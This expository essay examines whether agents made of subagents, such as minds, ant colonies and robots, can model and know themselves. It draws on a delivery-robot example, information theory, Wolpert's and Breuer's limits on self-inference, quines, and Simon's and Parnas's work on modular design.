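# Self-models and self-knowledge in agents made of subagents

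## What a composite agent, a self-model and unity are

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from the interaction of several semi-independent parts. Human minds, ant colonies, companies and some AI systems are all composite agents to some degree. This raises the questions of whether such an agent can have a single model of itself, how much the whole agent can know about what happens in its parts, and how much the parts can know about each other.

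For example, a hospital delivery robot might have three modules. The navigation module plans the route, drives the wheels and runs the loudspeaker. The battery module monitors the cells and rations current. The arm module holds the parcel. Each module has 10 bits of internal state, or ten yes-or-no settings, which allow 1,024 combinations. The whole robot has 30 bits and just over a billion combinations. Halfway down a corridor the robot stops, and a nurse asks it, "Why did you stop?"

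The parcel had slipped, so the arm had tightened its grip and its motor had drawn a surge of current. Because the cells were cold, the battery module capped the supply, and the wheels no longer got enough to turn. Navigation registers only that the wheels have stalled and that the battery module has sent it the code "low", one of its four codes (normal, low, critical, fault). The loudspeaker therefore announces that the battery is low, although it is three-quarters full. A correct answer needs one fact about the parcel, one about the cells and one about the wheels, and the robot has each of these in a different module.

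### Parts, interfaces and self-models

A module is a part with a specific job, whether or not it has goals. A subagent is a part that has something like beliefs and goals. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an agent. It instead uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which a thing is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. By that test the arm is only a module, because it closes its fingers until a pressure switch trips, and attributing a desire to it doesn't make it easier to predict. The battery module is a better candidate for a subagent. It keeps a running estimate of the charge and balances current demand against later need, and the quickest way to predict it is to treat the estimate as a belief and the safety of the cells as a goal.

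The word "subagent" can suggest more agency than the parts have. Kaj Sotala, who writes about subagents in human minds, allows that they may be fairly passive, such as different sets of beliefs that one system consults one at a time. Subagents can also conflict. In *Composite Agency*, Sharov and Tønnessen (2021) describe biological subagents as semi-autonomous parts of a union that is partly cooperative and partly antagonistic. Some of these parts break free or kill the organism they belong to. Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" applies the idea of subagents to human thought, and theories of group agents apply it to organisations.

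The interface between two parts is the set of signals through which one can affect or learn about the other. Navigation's interface with the battery module includes the four-way code, which sorts 1,024 battery states into four classes, with an average of 256 states per class. The power line is also an interface. The arm's surge reached the wheels through it in a fraction of a second, without any message. Coupling is how much, how fast and how directly the parts affect each other through their interfaces. Tight coupling does not guarantee good information. The arm had a large and immediate effect on the wheels, but navigation learned almost nothing about the arm from it.

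A self-model is a representation, inside a system, of that system's own states or workings, which the system uses to predict, report or act. Navigation's stored battery code is part of a self-model, however crude, because navigation plans routes with it and answers questions from it. A wiring diagram glued inside the robot's casing also represents the robot, but it is not a self-model because no module consults it. Engineers sometimes separate self-knowledge from its use. *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2011) defines self-awareness as knowledge about a system that the system itself has, and treats the choice of actions based on that knowledge separately, as "self-expression". The distinction is a sensible way to organise a design, but the definition seems too generous for self-knowledge, because a record that nothing ever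 reads might qualify.

Introspection, in a broad sense, is any process by which a mind comes to represent its own states. Philosophers usually require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions: the process must yield judgments about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about states that are current or only just past. Philosophers dispute three further conditions: that introspection is direct, that it detects a state that already existed, and that it takes some effort. A man who learns from a mirror that he is angry has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could learn it the same way. He has not used privileged access, which is a way of learning about one's own states that an outside observer of the same behaviour lacks.

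The "own mind only" condition is hard to apply to a composite agent. When navigation reads the battery code, the robot is doing something like introspection, but navigation is making an ordinary observation of another part of the robot. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from this difference, so a claim about what "the system" knows of itself is incomplete unless the writer specifies which system.

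### Central, shared and distributed self-models

"Unified self-model" can mean three things. The first is a central self-model, a model of the whole that one part holds. The philosopher Jenann Ismael's *Saving the Baby* (2006) gives the example of a ship that steers by a map. Crew and computers work out the ship's position from instrument readings, and someone plots it on the map. An officer or a program compares the position with the destination and picks a heading, the crew steers the ship on that heading, and the cycle repeats. The crew could be automatons that follow commands with no grasp of where the ship is. The ship's position would then be represented in exactly one place, but the ship could still steer for a harbour far beyond the range of its sensors. The robot would have a central self-model if its navigation module kept a table with an entry for each module, updated it every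 second and used it to plan. The arm and battery modules would not need access to the table.

The biologist Thomas Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, argues that central control requires a well-informed and highly intelligent supervisor, and that biological systems do without one when they have many subunits that cannot communicate or compute well enough.

In a shared self-model, all or most parts hold the same model of the whole. The robot would have one if navigation's table were copied into the arm and battery modules and the copies were kept in sync. Unlike the central version, this model would survive the loss of navigation, but it would be no more accurate. If the table wrongly listed the battery as low, all three modules would contain the same error. *MIRROR* (2025), a design for an AI reasoning system, comes close to this sense. Its components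 share no parameters, but they are supposed to keep consistent perspectives and priorities from turn to turn through a "unified self-model", and every component refers to the system as "I". The shared pronoun is weak evidence of a shared model, because components that read one another's text could pick it up and still differ on what the system is doing.

A distributed self-model is a model of the whole that exists only in the parts taken together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2005), in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems*, finds something similar in immune systems and ant colonies. She defines self-awareness as information about a system's global state that feeds back to control its low-level components. Harvester ants divide themselves among foraging, nest maintenance, patrolling and refuse work, and no ant assigns the jobs. An ant switches tasks partly according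 to how often it meets ants doing each task, which it can tell from chemical traces on their bodies. When the biologist Deborah Gordon put toothpicks around nests, more ants turned to maintenance, and they did so more reliably in older colonies, although the individual ants were no older. Mitchell's explanation is that ants in older colonies, which are larger, meet more other ants and so get a better sample of what the colony is doing. This fits the finding well, though large and small colonies may differ in other ways too.

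A sceptic can object that the spread of ants over tasks is the state of the colony, not a representation of it. If being in a state were enough to represent that state, every object would contain a perfect model of itself. The reply has to be that the rates at which ants encounter one another are the representation. These rates stand for something other than themselves, they can mislead, and the ants act on them.

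The robot can have a distributed self-model without the table. Suppose each module reports its own power shortage to only one neighbour: arm to battery, battery to navigation, and navigation to arm. Each module then cuts its own draw by the amount reported to it. The cuts add up to the robot's total shortage, so the robot as a whole slows by the right amount, but no module has the total. This robot has neither of the other two kinds of self-model. It regulates itself well but cannot tell the nurse its total shortage, because the loudspeaker belongs to the navigation module, which receives no report from the arm.

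### Four kinds of unity

People also call an agent unified for reasons that have little to do with its self-model. Four conditions need separate names: having one self-model (central, shared or distributed), unity of agency (acting as one agent with one course of action, even if its parts want different things), unity of consciousness, and agreement among goals.

An agent can have a single self-model without having unity of agency. Ismael describes a system that plots everything on a central map, deliberates over it and produces a running story about what it is doing and why, while separate subsystems that bypass the story control the behaviour. She takes this to be Dennett's picture of the human mind, at least in some of his writing, and finds it implausible because evolution seldom maintains structures that use many resources and do nothing. Even if the picture is implausible, it is coherent.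 In the robot, navigation could have a flawless table while the other modules don't respond to its commands, so that the arm lowers the parcel to the floor as the wheels drive off.

An agent can also be unified at a given moment while having several rival self-models. In *Speaking for Our Selves*, Humphrey and Dennett (1989) discuss what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder, in which one body has several "selves" that take turns in control, each with its own memories and its own account of who the person is. The case is better as an illustration than as evidence, because they knew of no patient who had met all their criteria for genuine multiple personality, and they took seriously the suspicion that therapists were producing the condition. Luke Roelofs makes a related, purely philosophical argument in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that a group could act seamlessly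 if its members thought only in terms of "we" and did not know which member each of them was. Such a group would have a model of itself, but its members would have no models of themselves as individuals.

Unity of consciousness covers a family of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) lists more than ten and focuses mostly on phenomenal unity. Two experiences have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have both at once, as when a driver sees a crowd cross the road while hearing a song on the radio. The entry also describes a zombie duplicate of the driver, which works identically but has no experience. The duplicate can still integrate and use the information from its eyes and ears, so it could have one self-model with no unity of consciousness. Companies show that unity of agency can also be separated from consciousness, since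 they sign and honour contracts and can be sued without anyone settling whether they feel anything.

Agreement among goals is the easiest to separate from the rest. The justices of a divided court may share an accurate picture of the court, including who voted which way, and still want opposite outcomes, so they have a shared self-model without agreement. The court also has unity of agency without agreement, because it issues one ruling that binds the dissenters. Ismael calls this resolution of many voices into one "univocity" and points out that the collective opinion need not be any simple function of the members' opinions. A single stream of consciousness can also hold two incompatible inclinations, as anyone who has noticed themselves putting off a piece of work knows. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* treats such weakness of will as disagreement between subagents about what to do.

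Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, put the gap between agency and agreement into mathematics. They treat a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the view that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. To form the composite, they raise each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

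P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …, where the weights β sum to 1.

A subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome. The subagent benefits from joining the composite if its expected welfare is at least as high under the composite's distribution as under its own.

Suppose the robot can only drive on or stop. Navigation assigns driving on a probability of 0.9, and the battery module assigns it 0.2. With equal weights, the composite assigns it 0.6. Navigation's expected welfare falls from −0.33 to −0.98 and the battery module's from −0.50 to −1.05, so both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two subagents with different probabilities can never both benefit. A subagent gains only when pooling moves it further toward the outcome it already favours, and pooling moves the two subagents toward each other, so at most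 one can gain.

This changes if there is a third outcome, in which the robot docks at a charger on the way. Navigation assigns a probability of 0.7 to docking, 0.299 to driving on and 0.001 to stopping dead. The battery module also assigns 0.7 to docking, but 0.001 to driving on and 0.299 to stopping dead. The composite then puts about 0.95 on docking, and the expected welfare of each module rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Docking gets nearly all the weight because each module gives almost no probability to the other's second choice. Such gains are not guaranteed, since Lee and colleagues also construct groups of subagents for which no choice of weights makes every member better off. In every case, though, the composite has a single distribution to act on. The model makes a strong assumption by using the same distribution for what a subagent expects and what it wants, and the battery module may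 well expect a stop it would rather avoid. But a system can settle on one course of action even when this leaves every part worse off, and this result about agency does not depend on that assumption.

Composite self-knowledge is mainly a problem of representation and agency. Consciousness matters only where a particular argument depends on it, and most of the arguments can apply to the zombie as well as to the driver.

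### Two answers

Humphrey and Dennett compare the human mind to the United States. A visitor who goes to Washington and asks for "Mr American Self", they write, will find no such person, only departments, courts and libraries that work in relative independence. Yet the country has a president, who is supposed to understand the state of the union better than anyone and speaks for it abroad, but does very little of what the country does. They think a human mind has a similar figurehead, a "Head of Mind" with a real but limited role in representing the person to himself and to the world. On this view, a composite agent can know itself only through an incomplete summary held by one of its parts. Anyone who questions the agent will always be talking to that part, and better engineering can at most improve the information it receives from the others.

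Mitchell's ants suggest the opposite answer, that the whole can know what no part knows. Edwin Hutchins takes the same view of people and machines in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. He treats an airliner's pilots and instruments as one system and asks how it represents information and passes it on, as psychologists ask of a single mind. If this view is right, navigation is the wrong place to look for the robot's self-knowledge. But its defenders have to show that this knowledge is more than facts scattered across the parts. The facts about the parcel, the cold cells and the stalled wheels were scattered in this way when the loudspeaker gave the battery as the cause.

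## How complete a self-model can be

The delivery robot has 2³⁰ joint states. Suppose the navigation module used all ten of its bits to model the whole robot. It could then sort the robot's states into at most 1,024 classes, one for each setting of its bits, and each class would contain at least 1,048,576 states on average. Better sensors would not help, because the module could not store the extra information. In practice the model would have to be even coarser, because the module also needs some of its bits for steering.

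Adding memory does not solve this, because the memory becomes part of the robot that has to be modeled. If the engineers add a 30-bit memory that copies all three modules, it can match every state the old robot could be in. But the robot now has 60 bits, so a complete model would have to tell apart 2⁶⁰ states with 2³⁰ settings.

The counting argument assumes that the robot's parts can vary independently. If the copying circuit never failed or lagged, the memory would always match the modules. Only 2³⁰ of the 2⁶⁰ conceivable states would ever occur, and the memory's contents would determine the state of the whole robot, including the memory itself. In practice the parts can usually vary independently, at least a little, because copying takes time and the memory shows the robot as it was a moment ago.

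### Why a part cannot mirror the whole

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, reached a similar limit without counting. He proved that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, sets out the structure of the argument, which is easy to follow on the robot, with navigation as the observer:

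1. Whatever navigation registers about the robot, it registers in its own state.
2. Every state of the whole robot includes some state of navigation. Mayburov calls this the restriction of the whole state to the observer.
3. If two states of the robot have the same restriction, navigation is in the same condition in both and cannot tell which one is actual.
4. The robot has degrees of freedom that navigation lacks, so at least one such pair exists. The arm might hold a parcel in one state and nothing in the other, with navigation's ten bits the same in both.

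Breuer's theorem assumes that the observer's information lies in its own state and that something outside the observer can change while that state stays the same. Neither assumption depends on quantum mechanics, and Breuer states the theorem for both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random. Mayburov thinks the quantum version uses the wrong rule for working out the observer's restricted state, but the classical argument doesn't need that rule. The theorem also works for systems with infinitely many states, where counting can mislead because a line has as many points as a plane. However, it guarantees only one indistinguishable pair of states, whereas counting gave a million states to a class.

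*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) criticizes an interpretation of quantum theory that relies on the theorem. It calls the requirement that a measuring apparatus encode the whole system, including itself, "highly contentious" and asks why anyone would expect an apparatus to do this. Even if an apparatus had enough capacity to copy everything outside it, its state alone would not show whether the copy was accurate. The robot's 30-bit memory has the same problem, since its contents might look ordinary an hour after the copying circuit had failed.

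The complaint seems fair as a point about physics, but for self-models the contentious requirement is what "a complete central self-model" means, so the theorem does rule that out, though little else. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* also observes that an observer's left hand is never more than two metres from her right. Because parts of one system constrain each other, one part can often infer something about the rest from its own state. If a robot's arm locks whenever its wheels turn, navigation can tell that the arm is locked when the robot is moving, without any message from the arm.

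Spreading the self-model over all the parts does not avoid the limit. If it occupies only some of each part's state, it leaves out whatever varies in the rest, and if it occupies all of that state, it is the system itself rather than a representation of it.

A part can, however, know a neighbour better than it knows itself. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) provides evidence from a deliberately simple physical theory, in which observers and the things they observe consist of classical particles with positions and momenta. An observer's record covers only half of its own variables, for example its positions, and the observer can learn at most half of another system's variables, even though the laws are fully deterministic.

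Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, then asked whether the blind spot in self-knowledge caused the limit of one half, and gave the observer a record of its entire state. The answer depends on whether the measurement has to be repeatable, meaning that a second run gives the same result. If it doesn't, the observer can learn everything about the state an object was in by swapping states with it, though this erases that state from the object. If it does, the limit returns whenever the observer has only partial information about the starting state of its measuring equipment.

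The limit of one half disappears when the observer has complete information about the equipment, even if its record covers only half of itself. Gonda and colleagues point out that this observer can learn the full state of any object up to half its own size, although its record cannot specify its own state. It is unclear how far this applies to real machines, because the theory allows only simple, linear interactions. The robot's digital modules are probably not subject to the limit, because a memory cell that engineers reset to zero before each reading is close to equipment with a fully known starting state.

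### Predicting oneself

The limits so far concern how much a part can hold, but the physicist David Wolpert found limits that would remain even if capacity were unlimited. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he argues that devices for observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure, and that their limits arise because each device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. He gives a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

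Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the way the device is set up in each history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no. Let Γ be some feature of a history, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

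in every history where X = x, the answer Y is yes exactly when Γ = γ.

A weather predictor therefore infers the noon sky if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" This test is lenient, since a device can pass even if it is right by accident or answers after noon.

Now let Γ be the device's own answer, so that one of the questions it must handle is whether that answer is no. Suppose the nurse asks navigation, "Is your answer to this question no?" and it can only reply yes or no. Yes would be wrong because its answer would then be yes, and no would be wrong because its answer would then be no. No setup can guarantee a correct reply, so for every device there is something it cannot infer. Wolpert stresses that this holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, for devices more powerful than any computer,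 and for a predictor whose input already contains the future value. Adding a second device to handle the problematic question and an overseer to choose between the two doesn't help, because all three together form a larger device that faces the same problem with its own answer.

The question is contrived, and it shows only a narrow limit on self-prediction. Either yes or no is a correct answer to "Is your answer to this question yes?" Prediction fails when the behaviour reverses it, as in a robot wired to turn left whenever it predicts a right turn and right whenever it predicts a left one. Wolpert rejects an older claim that a prediction about one's own future can never allow for the effect of learning the prediction, and points to adaptive control theory, where engineers routinely handle such effects. An ordinary navigation module may predict its next turn very well, but it can't be guaranteed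 to answer every question about itself correctly.

The result bears more directly on composite agents when there are two devices. If Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is no, they can't both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice only if they differ. Wolpert proves that two devices can never infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. In a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. This allows a central part that always predicts every other part's answers, but not a group in which every part does so.

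The theorem does not apply where one part's setup restricts another's, and Wolpert notes that such devices can sometimes infer each other. The modules of a tightly coupled robot may well be like this. The theorem also covers only inference that is certain to be correct, so it does not rule out a module that is right about its neighbours 99 times in 100. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems of this type, find the limits much looser once inference may be uncertain.

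Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, applies similar reasoning to an observer that checks its own reliability. Whether an observer perfectly detects some property of itself is a further property of that observer. To detect this further property perfectly, it would have to be able to return the verdict "I am not a perfect judge of this", which would refute itself if it were perfectly accurate. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, but allows that real observers may detect many properties with a high probability of success. A second observer could check the first, but would itself need checking. Similarly, adding a module to audit the robot's other modules provides a useful check but leaves the new module unaudited.

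### Programs that contain their own text

After all this it is tempting to conclude that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. That is false. Consider this instruction:

Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and many quines use the same trick. The quoted half describes the unquoted half, and using it twice produces the quotation as well, so there is no need for an endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

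The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that self-description doesn't depend on a trick with quotation marks. If all programs are numbered and φₙ is the function that program n computes, the theorem states that for any computable procedure f that turns every program number into a program number, there is some n for which φ_f(n) = φₙ. In other words, f leaves the behaviour of some program unchanged. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses the theorem to derive a self-describing program. Let r be the procedure that turns any number y into a program that prints y, whatever its input. By the theorem, there is an n such that program n behaves just like program r(n), which prints n. Program n therefore prints its own number, which is a complete description of it.

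This does not conflict with the counting argument, because a program's text can stay the same while the program runs, and a model of something with only one possible state doesn't have to distinguish between states. The engineers could put the robot's full code and wiring diagram on a read-only chip for navigation to consult. The chip's contents never change, so they would add nothing to the robot's 30 bits. Navigation could then look up what the battery module does when its cells are cold, but not whether they are cold now. An agent can therefore have a complete self-model of its fixed design, but a part cannot have a complete model of the whole agent's changing state. Answering the nurse's question requires both the rule that cold cells lead to a cap on current and the fact that the cells were cold.

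A system may contain a perfect description of itself and still be unable to work out some of its own future. Svozil separates determinism from predictability. A computer follows its program step by step, yet no general method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The recursion theorem also doesn't show how a system might discover its design by watching its own behaviour, and Svozil notes that the general problem of inferring a rule from behaviour is undecidable. The read-only chip would work because the engineers already had the plans, but people have no such chip.

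Reading a changing state is also difficult because measuring a part disturbs it. Svozil concedes that in classical physics one could in principle make the disturbance as small as one liked, for instance by having a very light part measure a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum disturbance, because the two parts must exchange at least one quantum, but this minimum is too small to matter in practice for a robot arm.

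### The regress argument

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue more broadly that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, they reason, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and of the awareness of that, and so on without end. An agent has limited resources and every process uses at least some minimum amount, so the chain cannot go on forever.

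The "therefore" is the weak step, because it holds only if awareness of a process must include awareness of everything in it. Brcic and Yampolskiy instead define being aware of something as observing it and modeling it predictively, and they add that the model is simpler than the process it models. A simpler model has to leave something out, and that can be the agent's awareness of the process.

The system monitor on an ordinary computer lists the running programs, including itself, with the memory each one uses. Its entry for itself is only a name and a few numbers. The list has no further entry describing that entry, so there is no infinite regress. If this is too limited to count as awareness, the regress argument needs a richer definition of awareness than the one it starts from.

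Brcic and Yampolskiy use the regress to derive a theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They draw an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, they treat a connected group of processes as one big process and apply the claim that no process can be aware of itself. This second case relies on the weak step in the regress. If two processes keep rough logs of each other, both are observed, and Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops are possible. The weaker claim that no part of an agent models everything in the agent still holds, but the counting argument already established it and quantified the limit.

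A good answer may need very few distinctions, so the number is less discouraging than it sounds. To explain the stop in the corridor, navigation needed the design rules and three yes-or-no facts: whether the wheels had stalled, whether the parcel had slipped, and whether the cells were cold. Those facts sort the robot's billion states into only eight classes, with an average of about 134 million states in each. That is far too coarse for a complete self-model, but it would have given the nurse the right answer and left seven of navigation's bits for driving. Navigation already had the first fact and had room for the other two, but it had no way to get them.

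## What one part needs to know about another

Two more wires would have given navigation the missing facts about the parcel and the cells. Engineers often leave such wires out on purpose, and evolution seems to leave out many too.

### Why interfaces are thin

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time they add a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon infers that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms,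 and that this is why so many of them consist of parts within parts.

The story explains why there are parts, but not why they exchange so little. Simon explains that with the example of a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

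Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. For example, how much a room warms its neighbour depends on the room's average temperature, not on which cubicle the heat came from. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature will change.

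A part of a composite agent can therefore often do its job with only a summary of its neighbours. But the summary works only if the neighbours settle faster than they affect anything else. The delivery robot did not meet this condition when the arm's surge reached the wheels in a fraction of a second. It is hard to tell how common near-decomposability is. Simon thinks it is widespread in nature, although very few conceivable systems have it. He also suggests that we might mostly fail to observe or understand complex systems without it, in which case the familiar examples are a biased sample.

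Engineers also want thin interfaces so that they can change one part without touching the rest. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses the example of a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each step, and all the modules work on the same stored tables. If a programmer changes how characters are packed into memory, every module has to change.

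In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines and hides how it does so. The others call a function to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 5. Changing how characters are packed then affects only the storage module. Parnas calls this principle "information hiding", and he chose each interface to "reveal as little as possible" about how its module works. He considered one of his own interfaces a design error because it specified the order of the shifted lines. The other modules didn't need that order to be specified, and specifying it ruled out a version of the program that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

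Information hiding restricts knowledge of a module's design more than knowledge of its current state. Other modules can request any character from the storage module, so they have access to everything it contains. Information hiding also mainly benefits programmers, and Parnas notes that programs built from his two designs could be identical once assembled. The principle still affects what a running system can know about itself, because designers who follow it have no reason to add a signal that no module needs.

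### Minimal coupling and what it costs

The limit of this policy is minimal coupling, in which parts exchange only what their joint task requires. All navigation may need for driving is whether it can draw full power, so a one-bit "battery low" signal could replace the four-way code. But to answer the nurse, navigation needs the reason power is short. A robot with minimal coupling for driving will probably be bad at explaining how it drives, even if every module works perfectly, because its designers didn't include explanation among its tasks.

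Information theory puts a number on the loss. Let B be the battery module's state, M the signal it sends, and A whatever navigation holds as a result. If M is navigation's only source of information about the battery, then

I(A; B) ≤ I(M; B) ≤ log₂(number of possible signals).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Navigation cannot recover a distinction missing from the signal, however it processes that signal.

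A one-bit signal sorts the battery module's 1,024 states into two classes. If all the states are equally likely and each class has 512 of them, the signal gives navigation one of the ten bits needed to identify the state. An alarm that covers only 128 states gives less, about 0.54 bits on average. When the alarm is on, it provides three bits by narrowing the possibilities to 128, but it is off seven times out of eight, and then 896 states remain possible. Cutting an interface lowers the limit on what one part can learn about the other without damaging either, as when surgeons separate the brain's two hemispheres.

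Information from signals can add up over time. Ten yes-or-no answers could identify one state out of 1,024 if each answer halved the remaining candidates and the battery's state didn't change in the meantime. A fixed alarm can't do this, because repeating the same answer ten times adds no information. An interface that carries little at once but lets one part query another in different ways may therefore be more useful than one that carries more but always gives the same report.

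The limit also changes if navigation has other sources. Let K be everything relevant that it has from elsewhere, such as its own sensors or the design rules on a read-only chip. Its total information about the battery can then be as high as

I(K; B) + log₂(number of possible signals).

Suppose the corridor is unheated and navigation has a thermometer. A reading of 2 °C makes cold cells likely, even though the battery module has sent nothing about temperature. If navigation also had the design rules, it could infer that "low" sometimes means a cap on current rather than an empty battery. In the extreme case, two robots with the same deterministic software, starting state and inputs would stay in identical states without exchanging any data.

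Such inferences depend on the parts continuing to match. If a technician installs a battery with a built-in heater, navigation will still infer that the cells are cold whenever the corridor is cold, and a one-bit interface can't carry a signal to correct it.

### Encapsulation and access

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised modules. Two of the properties he considered typical of modules are easy to confuse because both restrict the flow of information. An encapsulated module works without using most of what the rest of the mind knows. Limited central access means that the rest of the mind gets a module's results but few of the steps that led to them.

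The Müller-Lyer illusion shows encapsulation. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even to someone who has just measured them. Understanding speech shows limited access. A listener hears separate words in a continuous stream of sound, but can't report how she divided it up.

Only limited access directly restricts what the rest of the system can know about a module. Suppose the battery module takes no input from the arm or from navigation, but copies all ten of its bits to navigation. It is completely encapsulated, but navigation can still know everything about its current state. If it instead uses the parcel's weight, the delivery schedule and the weather forecast, but sends out only "low", it is hardly encapsulated at all, and navigation can learn almost nothing about what it is doing. Similarly, a viewer of the illusion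 who has measured the lines knows that her vision is misleading her, even though she can't correct it.

Encapsulation can still harm self-knowledge indirectly. If the module that holds the self-model or answers the questions is encapsulated, it can't use what the other parts have learned about themselves.

### The case for knowing more

Thin interfaces have advantages, but they limit what parts know about one another, and control usually improves with information. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow, whose brain increases heat production when its blood cools. If that were the only mechanism, the blood would have to cool before the body responded. But the cow's skin also senses cold air, so the body can produce extra heat before the blood temperature falls. Similarly, a battery module warned when the arm's grip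 tightened could prepare for the surge instead of reacting to it.

Conant and Ashby tried to prove that good control requires a model. In their set-up, the system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z, and the best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. If a regulator varies its response in some state and gets different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the state, R = h(S), which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

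This result is much weaker than their title suggests. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that h could be a constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) also notes that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so it doesn't have to infer the system's state.

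Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as signals arrive, but the beliefs may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one "belief", that the door is in one of the conditions in which it will stay open. This belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects also has beliefs under the theorem, but hers change with the evidence. The theorem doesn't determine whether a part is more like the detective or the doorstop, which is the question that matters for self-knowledge.

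Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator needs a more substantial model. The regulator receives some information and has to store or pass on a summary of it before finding out which decision it faces. The summary must use as few bits as possible while still allowing optimal decisions. If the possible decisions are varied enough, such a summary is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the information received.

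The minimal coupling between two parts depends heavily on the range of tasks. If navigation only has to choose between driving and waiting, one bit from the battery module may be enough. But navigation might later have to plan a longer route, accept a heavier parcel or answer a nurse. If it can't query the battery module again, the original message must already contain whatever any of these tasks could require. This suggests that versatile agents need wider interfaces between their parts than specialised ones do, or at least interfaces that allow follow-up queries.

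### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability P. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

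√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most about 0.14 for one that is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent. The maximum error shrinks as goals get longer, so an agent that can pursue very long goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an engineer wants to use only navigation's choices to find out how often the battery module grants a request for extra current. She offers navigation two goals: make 50 requests and have at most k granted, or make 50 and have more than k granted. Navigation's first move shows which goal it chose. She repeats the offer for each k from 0 to 49. If navigation picks "more than k" up to k = 34 and "at most k" from k = 35 onwards,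 the chance of a grant is about 35 in 50, or 0.7. Navigation could not have chosen well each time unless its policy somehow contained that figure.

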